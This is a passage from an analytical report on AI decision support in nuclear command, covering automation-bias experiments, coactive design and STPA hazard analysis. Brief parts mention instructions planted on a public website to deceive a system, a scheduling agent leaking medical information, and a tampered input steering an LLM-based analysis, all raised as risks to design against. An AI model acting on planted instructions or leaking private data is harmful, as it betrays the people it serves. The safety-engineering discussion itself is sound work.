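Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised five times and then saw ten more aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each. After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst suggested an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

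The table covers only AI advice on the easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

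The adjusted figures are the more useful measure of automation bias because they cover only trials in which the advice was wrong. They are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, with 95% confidence intervals of 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap but do not claim to have proved it. The two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets came from one country and the public from nine. The public's practice score was also barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to somebody else. Adjusting for practice scores helps with this, but five practice answers are a crude measure of skill.

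The last row of the table seems to show that both groups stubbornly refused good advice. It probably overstates this. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only trials in which the AI system contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 520 trials with AI advice:

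236 × 5 × 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 524

The results table lists 516 trials, but random advice would contradict a cadet's choice between two answers only about half the time, or in around 260 of them. The table seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to switch. If so, the 44% includes many people who were right from the start.

The effect of the testing labels may matter more for nuclear command. Cadets switched after 8.5% of suggestions from an adviser described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% from one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or a machine made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the experiment assigned the labels independently of whether the advice was right, so the labels could not help cadets judge the advice. A missile warning officer might give the same extra trust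 to a language model that had passed extensive tests on conventional planning, even if none of those tests resembled an ambiguous launch.

### When advice helps

Relying too little on a machine can also be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own mistaken one.

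The West Point experiment also provides some evidence that advice improved decisions. Its design implies that the advice was correct in about 258 of the 516 trials. Cadets failed to switch in 229 of those, so they corrected a wrong answer in roughly 29. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 20. The difference is small enough to be chance, but cadets may have gained slightly from advice that was no better than guessing, because they could check each suggestion against the picture.

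A good adviser would do much better. Suppose it were right 90% of the time and cadets responded at the same rates. In 1,000 trials, they would correct about 100 answers and spoil about 8:

900 × (29 ÷ 258) ≈ 101

100 × (20 ÷ 258) ≈ 8

The rates would probably change. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Even so, the calculation shows why a ban on machine advice could reduce the total number of correct decisions. For a launch decision, counting errors is not enough, because believing one false report of an attack could outweigh any number of small improvements.

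The lack of real stakes is a stronger objection to these experiments than to the games. A language model has nothing to lose in either a game or a real crisis. It receives text in both, so the main worry is that it may respond differently to text that looks like a game. Rivera's team reduced this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences. But a cadet completing a survey for a tiny amount of course credit is in a very different position from an officer who may help to start a war. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose, though extreme time pressure might have the opposite effect on officers. The survey's error rates are therefore a poor guide to what a nuclear warning crew would do.

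### A test of analysis against recommendation

None of these experiments shows whether a recommendation makes people more likely to accept a wrong analysis. Kahn and colleagues call the machine's suggestion a recommendation, but their participants had to identify an aircraft, not choose whether to fire, and the four-stage model classes identification as information analysis.

A direct test could use the ambiguous launch. Serving officers would work through several versions of it, some of them real attacks and others missile tests or satellite launches. All would see the satellite and radar reports, but a language model would give each group different help:

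- no advice
- an assessment of what the object is
- a recommended option, with no assessment
- an assessment and a recommended option together

The model would usually be right, but in one version it would mistake a test for an attack. Researchers would record each officer's estimate and preferred option before and after the advice. They would also record what further evidence the officer asked for, because the aircraft experiment could not detect people overlooking something that the machine had failed to mention. The most important comparison would come from the version with the mistake:

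effect of the recommendation = error rate with both − error rate with the assessment alone

A large positive result would support Parasuraman and colleagues' advice to automate analysis more heavily than the choice of action. A result near zero, with high error rates in both groups, would suggest that the assessment had already determined the decision and that withholding the recommendation did little to prevent errors.

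A fifth group of officers could receive the assessment and the recommendation from two models that shared no context. If they made fewer errors than officers who received both from one model, that would be evidence that merging the stages itself causes errors.

The experiment would need many officers. For the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number in each group is roughly:

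n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in the two groups. If a recommendation raised the error rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 officers in each group would be enough. If it raised the rate from 10% to 12%, researchers would need more than 3,800 in each, which may be more trained warning officers than they could recruit. They could give each officer several misleading scenarios, but officers who noticed one of the model's mistakes would probably trust it less in later scenarios.

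A second version of the experiment should put teams through a whole emergency conference. One sceptical adviser might stop an error that most people would accept if they were deciding alone, but the team could also miss it because of the lapse in checking that Sagan described.

A command that replaced its language model every few months would have to retest the model's advice each time. It could rely on the officers' results for longer if the new model's advice was about as accurate and persuasive as the old model's and its mistakes were about as easy to spot.

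## Would mapping who depends on whom describe the system better?

The aircraft experiments paired one person with one adviser. In the ambiguous-launch case, by contrast, the conference relies on a duty officer, who relies on a language-model system, which relies on a satellite report and whatever documents it finds. *Interdependence* means the ways people and machines rely on one another to do a joint task. Several frameworks start with these relationships and cover the whole group of people and machines, whereas the four-stage model starts with one person's task.

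### The group as the unit of study

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins helped develop *distributed cognition*, the idea that people, tools and procedures can together hold and process knowledge in ways that none of them can alone. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) traces one small task on the MD-80 airliner. As the aircraft slows to land, the pilots have to extend parts of the wing, and each wing setting has a minimum safe speed. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they vary from flight to flight.

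About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a display, opens a booklet at the card for that weight and reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots then slide small markers to those speeds on the rims of their own dials. For an aircraft of 122,000 pounds, the first marker goes at 227 knots. When the needle gets close to it, the flying pilot calls for the next wing setting. Hutchins argues that the markers let the cockpit as a whole store the speeds, without improving either pilot's memory, so a pilot only has to see whether a needle is near a marker.

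A booklet and a sliding marker involve almost no automation, so a stage rating would miss most of this arrangement. Hutchins's account also shows where the arrangement could fail. The speeds on the card, on both dials and in the spoken exchange all come from one reading of the weight, so if a pilot opened the booklet at the wrong card, the speeds would all be wrong but still agree. Either pilot can catch this mistake by comparing the weight printed on the card with the display a few inches away. The comparison wouldn't help if the display itself were wrong.

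Hutchins based his account, which he calls somewhat stylised, on an airline's manual and his observations of more than 100 flights. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* later argued that this account and a similar one improved on studies of individual pilots but still fell short of describing the cockpit as a system.

*Distributed situation awareness* applies the same idea to knowing what is going on. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues define it in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* as the knowledge active for a specific task within a system, whether a person or a device holds it. They studied simulated attacks in the operations room of a British frigate. An observer plugged into a crew member's console to hear the radio traffic, and the team interviewed an expert about the decisions. They used this material to draw a network of 64 "knowledge objects",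 such as threat, range and intent. Twelve had five or more links to others. The crew used five of the twelve when identifying targets and ten when engaging them.

Stanton and colleagues concluded that the links in such a network matter more than its nodes. In their view, crew members need to know who is likely to hold a given piece of information, but they do not all need the same picture. Extra sharing could even do harm by causing delays or drawing attention to the wrong things. That is a useful warning for anyone who wants to show every sensor report to every official at a launch conference. But the team presented these ideas as a theory that needed more evidence, and did not test whether changing the links improved a crew's performance.

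A network map drawn from one situation may also be wrong for another. *Macrocognition in Submarine Command and Control* compares three kinds of operation in a simulated submarine control room and reports that the networks differed significantly with the type of operation and its demands. A map based on NORAD's thousands of routine conferences might therefore misrepresent a conference about a real attack.

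Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed in 1983 that designers treat a person and a machine as one *joint cognitive system* and ask how well it copes with its work. For example, Cook and Woods's study *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* followed physicians through 22 heart and chest operations with a new computer system. The system created extra work that tended to fall at the busiest moments, a pattern known as *clumsy automation*. The physicians adjusted both the system and their own way of working, so a rating based on the designer's specification would soon have stopped matching how the system was used.

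Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe the same kind of failure at sea. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite navigation signal, and its equipment switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The electronic chart still showed the ship on course, and the crew followed it for more than 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. The level of automation on the bridge was the same before and after the signal failed, but the chart now depended on a much worse source, and nothing on it made this clear to the crew. Replacing paper charts can also remove a safeguard that isn't in any job description, because mariners who plot positions on paper also check each other's work and share their doubts.

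### Why coactive design rejects dividing up the tasks

Distributed cognition and related theories are better for explaining how a group works than for guiding an engineer's design. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and others, most of them at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, developed *coactive design* to try to give engineers a procedure for deciding what to build. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex teams of people and machines, because the levels take too little account of interdependence.

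*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons for this. The best person or machine for a task can change with the situation. Adaptive automation tries to handle this by reassigning tasks during operation, but designers struggle to determine which tasks to move and when. Changing one party's role also changes everyone else's work in ways that are hard to foresee. Finally, a plan that only assigns tasks leaves out coordination. For example, assigning the search to a language model and the judgement to a duty officer does not settle what the officer needs to know about the search.

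The criticism is slightly unfair because the four-stage model's design procedure also covers how automation changes people's work. But the procedure ends by setting a level of automation for each stage, without specifying what information the people and machines must exchange.

Johnson and colleagues define *capacity* as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources a party needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks any of these depends on others. Some of these relationships are *hard*, meaning the task is impossible without them, and others are *soft*, meaning they are helpful but optional, such as a timely warning.

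Relying on help can also create new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles and then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a duty officer who cannot search the databases in ten minutes may rely on a language model to search them, and then needs a way to see what it searched for.

Coactive design sets three requirements for managing such relationships, and each applies in both directions:

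- *Observability*: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's condition and of what the other knows.
- *Predictability*: each party behaves predictably enough for the other to plan around it.
- *Directability*: each party can influence the other, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

The aim is to provide enough of each for the job. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can cause as much trouble as too little.

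### How an interdependence analysis works

The method has three steps, which designers repeat as the system develops. In the first, they list the tasks and the capacities each task requires. They then set out the possible team arrangements, with one party performing the task and the others supporting it, and rate each party by colour. The colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

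| Colour | Rating of the performer | Rating of a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but not enough | Must help if the task is to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Designers first look for places where a performer lacks a capacity that a supporter could provide, where a supporter could back up an unreliable performer, and where capacities overlap. For each relationship they want to support, they write down who must observe, predict or direct what. In the second step they choose or build something that meets those requirements. In the third they check how it affects the other relationships, because a fix for one may damage another.

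Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier robot that could drive around obstacles but often could not tell whether an obstacle was passable. The robot would be yellow as a performer, and a human operator would be yellow as a supporter. The operator has to see the obstacle (observability), the operator's answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask before it proceeds (predictability). The robot's developer met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

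### The ambiguous launch as a set of dependencies

The table applies the analysis to the main relationships in the ambiguous-launch case.

| Who needs what from whom | Who can check it | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| The language-model system needs an accurate launch report from the satellite crew | The duty officer, by calling the crew | The system assesses a false reading as a real launch |
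| The duty officer needs a record of its searches from the system | The officer, if the record is short enough to read | A one-sided search looks complete |
| The conference needs the source of each claim from the duty officer | Nobody at the conference, if the page lists no sources | Officials mistake a machine's inference for an observation |
| The conference needs the radar report directly from the radar site | Any official who can see both sensor reports | The second source reaches officials only in the system's words |
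| The allied command needs a message from the system that is clearly only a question | The duty officer, if the system waits for approval | Allied crews go on alert |
| The conference needs news of any alert from the allied command | The duty officer, by telephone | Officials choose to wait without knowing that forces have moved |

The third row is the most important one that stage ratings omit. Suppose one version of the system marks every sentence of its assessment as a sensor reading, a retrieved document or the model's own inference, and another version produces unmarked prose. Both have the same ratings at all four stages. An official using the first version can ask the satellite crew about a doubtful reading, but an official using the second doesn't know which sentences to doubt or whom to ask. In the reported incident with the Chinese ship, the analyst's second use of AI produced much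 the same kind of unmarked prose.

The colour ratings also distinguish between two kinds of human oversight that could both satisfy a rule that a human must approve every assessment. A duty officer with access to the sensor data is yellow as a supporter in judging what the satellite has seen, because he can make the system's judgement more reliable. An officer who sees only the finished page is close to red, because he can refuse to pass it on but has no information with which to correct it.

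Another remedy, besides marking the sources, is to let officials overhear the people who produced the data. Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods (1999) spent more than 130 hours observing Space Shuttle mission control, where staff in different places used shared voice channels to listen to relevant conversations without interrupting them. At a launch conference, officials might hear doubt in a satellite operator's voice that a one-page summary would leave out. NORAD's staff had some of this ability to listen in after Brown had voice circuits kept open in 1980. When language-model agents exchange text, people can't follow the conversation unless a designer shows them that text.

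A more formal version of the method helps with the last two rows. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines an interdependence between two parties, *i* and *j*, as a pair of actions in which *j*'s earlier action supplies something that *i*'s later action requires:

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ)

Here add(aⱼ) is the set of facts that *j*'s action makes true, and pre(aᵢ) is the set of facts that must be true before *i* can act. The paper counts such a pair as constructive only if it contributes to the goal and does not just pass something in a circle. In its example, one party hands another an onion, which must not come back unchanged. If the allied command heard about the launch only from the system's question and then reported a possible attack, it would be returning the system's own claim unchanged, so the report would not confirm anything.

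### Evidence that the method improves design

The best quantitative evidence comes from a 2013 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and turn on a valve, and drive a car. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and rewarded teams that sent less data, to encourage robots that needed little supervision. The IHMC team accepted the penalty for sending more data and designed its system for cooperation between the operator and the robot.

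IHMC came first of 26 teams, scoring 52 of a possible 60 points to the runner-up's 39. The two teams' robots fell 12 times each. Johnson and colleagues attribute IHMC's result to its system's ability to recover when something went wrong.

They also describe a design decision that the analysis helped them correct. The team had recorded a sequence of movements for grasping and lifting the hose, which the robot could play back automatically. This kept failing because the robot could not tell whether it had grasped the hose, and the automatic sequence gave the operator no chance to check. The team first let the operator preview each step, and then also change, repeat or skip steps.

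In the contest's five hose runs, the robot used 50 such sequences. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight. The operator moved the robot's arms through a convenient graphical tool in 99% of commands and adjusted individual joints in the rest, but IHMC would have failed three of the five runs without those joint adjustments. The direct telephone line from a duty officer to a sensor site could be just as important, even if it is rarely used.

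These figures are encouraging, but they do not show how much the method contributed. The winning team reported them itself, and it did not also compete with a different method. IHMC also put a lot of work into a reliable walking program, which would have helped under any approach.

Roboticists have continued to use coactive design. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) describes a walking robot whose operator could approve or reject its planned path and then its planned footsteps. For a robot that opens doors, *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) uses coloured ratings and arrows to find the weak points. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a later analysis that credits the method for IHMC's success in a 2015 contest with physical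 robots. These papers show that engineers find coactive design practical, at least for a robot and its operator.

None of these works compares designers who used interdependence analysis with designers who used stage ratings. Such a test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could give two groups of engineers, one using each method, the same description of a warning network with a dozen planted faults, such as a centre that cannot see its own outgoing messages. They would then count the faults each group found, the harmless features it reported as faults, and the hours it spent.

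### Small teams, shared aims and secret systems

The IHMC analysis had two parties, the operator and the robot. If each of *n* parties could be the performer, with the others in support, every capacity requires *n* × *n* ratings:

2² = 4

6² = 36

250² = 62,500

Two parties therefore need 4 ratings for each capacity. The six parties in the ambiguous-launch table need 36, and the roughly 250 systems of US nuclear command need 62,500. Designers can skip arrangements that make no sense, such as a radar authorising a launch. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) argues more broadly that models of human-machine teaming tend to assume one person with one machine, although many separate teams respond to emergencies such as wildfires. In a large command, the practical approach is to follow one kind of message from its source to the people who act on it.

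Another survey, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), objects that existing studies of interdependence rely on fixed boundaries between tasks. In the launch case, those boundaries move within minutes, for example when a question to an ally becomes the start of an alert. Designers would have to draw a new table for each change they could foresee.

Coactive design also assumes that the parties are working together. A rival state is part of the feedback loop in a crisis, but it is not a teammate, and nobody can ask it what it needs to observe. An analysis of the NATO side in 1983 might have shown that Perroots needed to know how Soviet forces were likely to interpret the exercise and that nobody was responsible for telling him, but it would not have explained the Soviet response.

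An attacker creates a similar problem. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) criticises coactive design for neglecting robustness and security. The table's colours rate how well one party can help another but not how well it could deceive the other, so the table would not show, for example, instructions planted on a public website.

The method describes delegated authority somewhat better than stage ratings do. A table for the British letters of last resort would include the prime minister who wrote the letter, and would show that by the time a commander opens it, the prime minister can no longer observe or direct anything.

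Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Hutchins flew in the cockpits, Patterson and colleagues sat in mission control, and Stanton's team listened in on a naval crew. Outside analysts have no such access to nuclear command, so the table above describes an invented case. Officials could do the analysis in secret and announce that they had done it, but outsiders couldn't judge its quality. The false alarms of 1980 are an exception, because much of the official record is public.

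The analysis also yields no simple rule for a treaty. Two governments might agree that people must be able to observe, predict and direct any AI that informs a nuclear decision, and then disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) lists as an open research question how much of each quality is enough for a given task. A government would also hesitate to show a rival which links its warning system depends on, because the rival could use that information to choose targets.

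### Where stage ratings are the better shorthand

The robot that asked about obstacles also made the decision itself if the operator did not answer in time. It still met the three requirements of coactive design, since the operator could see the obstacle, expect the question and influence the result. The ten-level scale does capture this feature, because it places the robot closer to level 6 than to level 5. For a weapon, that difference is more urgent than most of what an interdependence table contains, and a negotiator can state it in one sentence.

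Stage ratings also require much less inside knowledge than a dependency map. A parliamentary committee can ask whether software now ranks the options that reach a national leader, and whether it did five years ago. A minister can answer without revealing how the command posts are connected. If the two answers differ, the committee knows which function to ask about next, and officials with access can map the dependencies around it.

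## Would analysing control loops for hazards do better?

A dependency map shows what people and machines need from each other, but a designer also has to find the orders and messages that could lead to disaster. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for this that relies on a *control structure*, a map of who can command whom in a system and what information each controller gets back.

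Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, treats an accident as a failure of control, in which people, software and rules failed to keep a system within safe limits. A controller can be an autopilot, a duty officer, a military command or a regulator. She counts training, law and an organisation's culture as forms of control, as well as direct orders.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

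Two older methods analyse hazards by looking at failures. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers work out what would happen if each part failed. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces the use of such methods to the 1940s. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) objected that accident models built on failure events can take only limited account of software errors, complex human decisions and organisational risks.

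The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates her point. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced brief false signals, which was normal. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, but the designers had not allowed for how they would interact.

Every controller needs a model of what it controls, which Leveson calls a *process model*. For a person, this is a mental model. She argues that many accidents in complex systems happen because a controller acts on a process model that no longer matches the facts. For example, the lander's software had recorded "landed" while the spacecraft was still falling.

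She also lists the conditions under which engineers can study parts separately and add up the results. The parts must work independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that engineers can examine one pair of parts at a time. The alerts of 1983 violated the condition about feedback. Rating each stage of a task separately requires much the same assumptions.

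### The steps of the method

Leveson's method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps, the first of which covers both losses and hazards:

1. Name the *losses*, which are the outcomes to prevent, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that would create a hazard in some situation.
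4. Trace how each unsafe action could come about.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- A controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- A controller gives a command that is wrong or unsafe.
- A controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A controller stops a suitable command too soon or continues it too long.

### The ambiguous launch as a control problem

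In the ambiguous-launch case, the first loss is the use of nuclear weapons by mistake. The second is a failure to carry out a valid order. Two hazards lead to them:

- *False preparation*: forces prepare for war although no attack is under way.
- *Lost capacity*: an attack is under way, and the forces or their commanders can no longer carry out an order.

The national leader, at the top of the control structure, can order or cancel a strike. The conference can order aircraft to disperse and order staff to prepare a strike. The duty officer can send an assessment to the conference and an all-clear to an allied command. The language-model system can point a radar and send a question to the allied command. The allied duty officer can put bomber crews on alert and stand them down.

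Information travels in the other direction. The satellite crew reports to the duty officer. The system collects radar reports and condenses everything into one page, which is nearly all the conference sees. The conference learns of an allied alert only if somebody telephones. The rival state is outside the structure, but it can observe the alerts, and the same satellites and radars will detect its response.

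| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The conference does not disperse the aircraft during a real attack | Lost capacity |
| Wrongly given | The conference orders staff to prepare a strike after a missile test | False preparation |
| Wrong time or order | The all-clear reaches the allied command before the system's question, and the question then puts the crews on alert | False preparation |
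| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The system keeps a radar on the test range after the object has proved harmless, and the radar misses an attack from elsewhere | Lost capacity |

The case in the first row can arise from a false picture of events. Suppose the launch is a real attack. At minute six, a distant radar reports no detection because the missile is still below its horizon. The page correctly shows that radar has not detected a missile. Officials take this to mean that the radar looked in the right place and found nothing, so they conclude that there is no missile and wait.

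*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) gives three places to look for a cause. The controller may choose badly, somebody may carry out the command badly, or the feedback may be missing or inadequate. Here the feedback is inadequate because "no detection" has two meanings. The remedy is a *safety constraint*, a rule the system must always obey. In this case, the rule is that every report of no detection must state whether the radar could have detected the object. This protects against both losses, because finding nothing when the radar had a clear view is good evidence against an attack.

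The analyst would then check the other two places. The conference's rules may require it to wait for a second sensor even when none can report in time, or its order to disperse may not reach one of the airfields.

### Standing orders and foreign reactions

In a control structure, pre-delegation is a standing command that the leader gives in advance, so an analyst can apply the same four tests to it. If the leader never gives it, the forces may be unable to respond after his death. SAC's instruction to alert crews at any indication of attack was unsafe as written, because it also covered false indications. An authorisation can also last too long, which is why Eisenhower's lapsed once a commander could reach the president.

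The diagram also shows what information the leader no longer receives. A British prime minister's letter appears as a line from the prime minister to the submarine commander, with no line back when the letter is used. The analyst then has to identify what replaces that feedback, which here is the long procedure the commander completes before opening the letter. Leveson's general diagram has one hierarchy for the people who operate a system and another for those who develop it, so it can also include a programmer or war planner whose work ended years earlier.

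A control-loop diagram shows feedback between states as a chain of lines. For 1983, one line would run from NATO's exercise to Soviet observers, another from those observers to Soviet forces, and a third from the forces back to Perroots. He could see the Soviet activity, but no line carried information to him about what had prompted it. Engineers can also label the diagram with how strongly each part responds, so it could include the multiples from the two-state alert model if anybody could measure them. Stage ratings don't include these connections or response strengths.

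### The missile defence study

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA on the Ballistic Missile Defense System, which fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Leveson dates the work to 2005, just before the system's deployment and field testing. The system joined ship-based sensors, early warning radars, command software and ground-based interceptors. Each had its own safety programme, but engineers had developed many of them separately, and combining them created new risks. The agency assessed two configurations of the full system.

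The analysts filled in a worksheet for each command that one part of the system could give another, with a prompt for each way the command could go wrong. The real control structure is not public, so Pereira and colleagues explain the work with a fictional interceptor system. Their main example is a command called "fire enable", which readies a launch station to accept launch instructions. The hazard is an accidental interceptor launch.

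They describe two ways the station could receive the command with no threat present. In the first, the software requires at least one "active" track of an incoming object. Operators choose what makes a track inactive, such as a period with no radar data. If they deselect every option, old tracks stay active indefinitely, and one mistaken operator command then enables firing immediately.

The second involves tests with a simulated interceptor. If somebody reconnects the launch station to live interceptors, the fire control software receives the update after a short delay, and a test command sent during that delay would reach a real weapon. NORAD's warning system mixed test and live data in a similar way in 1979 and 1980.

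Leveson adds a third case from the same analysts, in which the commands to enable and disable firing travel by different channels. A delayed "enable" could arrive after the "disable" meant to cancel it, leaving the station ready to fire at an object the system had already identified as friendly.

In the first two cases every part works as intended, so a search for broken parts tends to miss the fault. According to Pereira and colleagues, the results gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, and the agency used them to plan fixes. But neither they nor Leveson say how many flaws the real system had or what the agency changed. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and his co-authors worked for a safety engineering company. Their account is good evidence that STPA can handle a large military system, but it can't show how many dangers the analysis missed.

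The missile defence study also addressed only the "never" half of the always/never requirement. The analysts recorded a missing "fire enable" command as no hazard, because nothing launches without it, though they noted that the omission might affect the mission. In nuclear command, the equivalent omission is a failure to carry out a valid order, so an analysis that copied the study's single hazard would leave out one of the two losses.

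### Comparison with older methods

Pereira and colleagues preferred STPA to fault trees partly because a fault tree offers no guidance on which events to include. The result depends on the analyst's experience, and there is no clear way to tell when the tree is complete. STPA is complete when the analyst has examined every control action.

That makes the work finite but not necessarily short. The ambiguous-launch structure has ten control actions, each of which can go wrong in four ways. Whether an action is unsafe also depends on the circumstances. If five yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether a radar could see the object, the number of cases is:

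10 × 4 × 2⁵ = 1,280

An analyst can dismiss most of these quickly, but a real command has far more than ten control actions. The list also omits anything missing from the diagram.

Leveson, who invented STPA, writes that it and related tools have proved much more powerful than older ones in both analytical and empirical evaluations, but her essay gives no figures. Rising and Leveson (2018) extended the use of STPA to space launch vehicles. The test with planted faults suggested for coactive design could include a third group of engineers, who would use STPA.

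### STPA and AI systems

Recent applications to AI mostly concern language-model agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) begins with an agent that reschedules meetings and emails the people affected. If a meeting clashed with a medical appointment, the agent could move the meeting and then tell colleagues what the appointment was for. Reading the calendar and sending email are each harmless alone, but together they can leak private information.

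The team adapted STPA to derive requirements from such losses, then turned the requirements into exact rules about which data may flow where and which actions must follow which. The rules would block some actions, require others, allow some freely, and allow the rest only with a person's approval. A program outside the agent would enforce the rules, so safety would not depend on the agent obeying them.

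Software checking a formal model of the design found that private data could leak without the rules. With the rules in place, it found no leak in any sequence of steps up to a set length. The program that would enforce the rules on a working agent had not yet been built. In the ambiguous-launch case, a similar rule could require every question to an ally to be followed by a message about the outcome.

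*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analysis. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include unlogged model calls, two results from different versions of the model, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A military command that used such a tool to search its own network for hazards would have to guard against the same problems.

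These studies show that engineers can draw a control structure around a language model, but drawing one does not make the model safe. Leveson herself wants AI kept out of NC3. She argues that simple, conservative engineering has helped prevent nuclear catastrophe, and that nobody can currently justify enough trust in AI, even with the new methods of analysis.

Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, are less strict. They rate AI for decision support as relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, but say it needs more research, and they oppose AI for automated retaliation. Both works predate the integrated systems of 2026, and "decision support" now covers very different things. Engineers can test the few control actions of a program that puts radar reports into a standard form. Leveson's objection applies much more strongly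 to a language model that chooses its own searches and writes to allies, because it has many more control actions.

Doshi and colleagues come close to her position for the most dangerous uses. They conclude that in high-stakes settings, agents may warrant very limited autonomy or "exclusion altogether".

### Nuclear fail-safe reviews

A government could use STPA within a *fail-safe review*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that aim to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, Congress ordered one in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The act required an independent advisory committee to examine the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems. The 2022 Nuclear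 Posture Review included NC3 and the warning system among those systems. A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Biennial assessment and report on the delivery platforms for nuclear weapons*, requires officials to assess delivery platforms and the command system in every even-numbered year.

In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take account of AI. It argues that the debate about a human in the loop is too narrow, because AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that could influence a nuclear decision. It warns that older reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that systems behave largely as designed and engineers can test them adequately.

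NTI's definition and its account of the congressional mandate give the purpose of a review but don't specify a method. There appears to be no public evidence that the US review used STPA or anything similar. STPA would suit the purpose because it covers people, software and organisations together and can find dangers even in systems that behave as designed. Reviewers would have to add the failure to carry out a valid order to the losses they consider, because NTI's definition covers only unwanted use. Otherwise, they could recommend locks and delays without counting the valid orders these might stop.

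### What the analysis cannot settle

STPA produces no probabilities. It would show that requiring a second officer to confirm every launch order affects both mistaken and valid orders, but not which effect is larger. A government deciding whether to require confirmation needs some view on that. Leveson replies that software and people do not fail at random like worn parts, so any probabilities would be guesses. The earlier example of two warning channels supports her, since a small shared component was enough to make the usual calculation wrong. Still, the specification in the missile defence paper requires accidental launch to be "improbable", and STPA alone cannot show that a design meets such a requirement.

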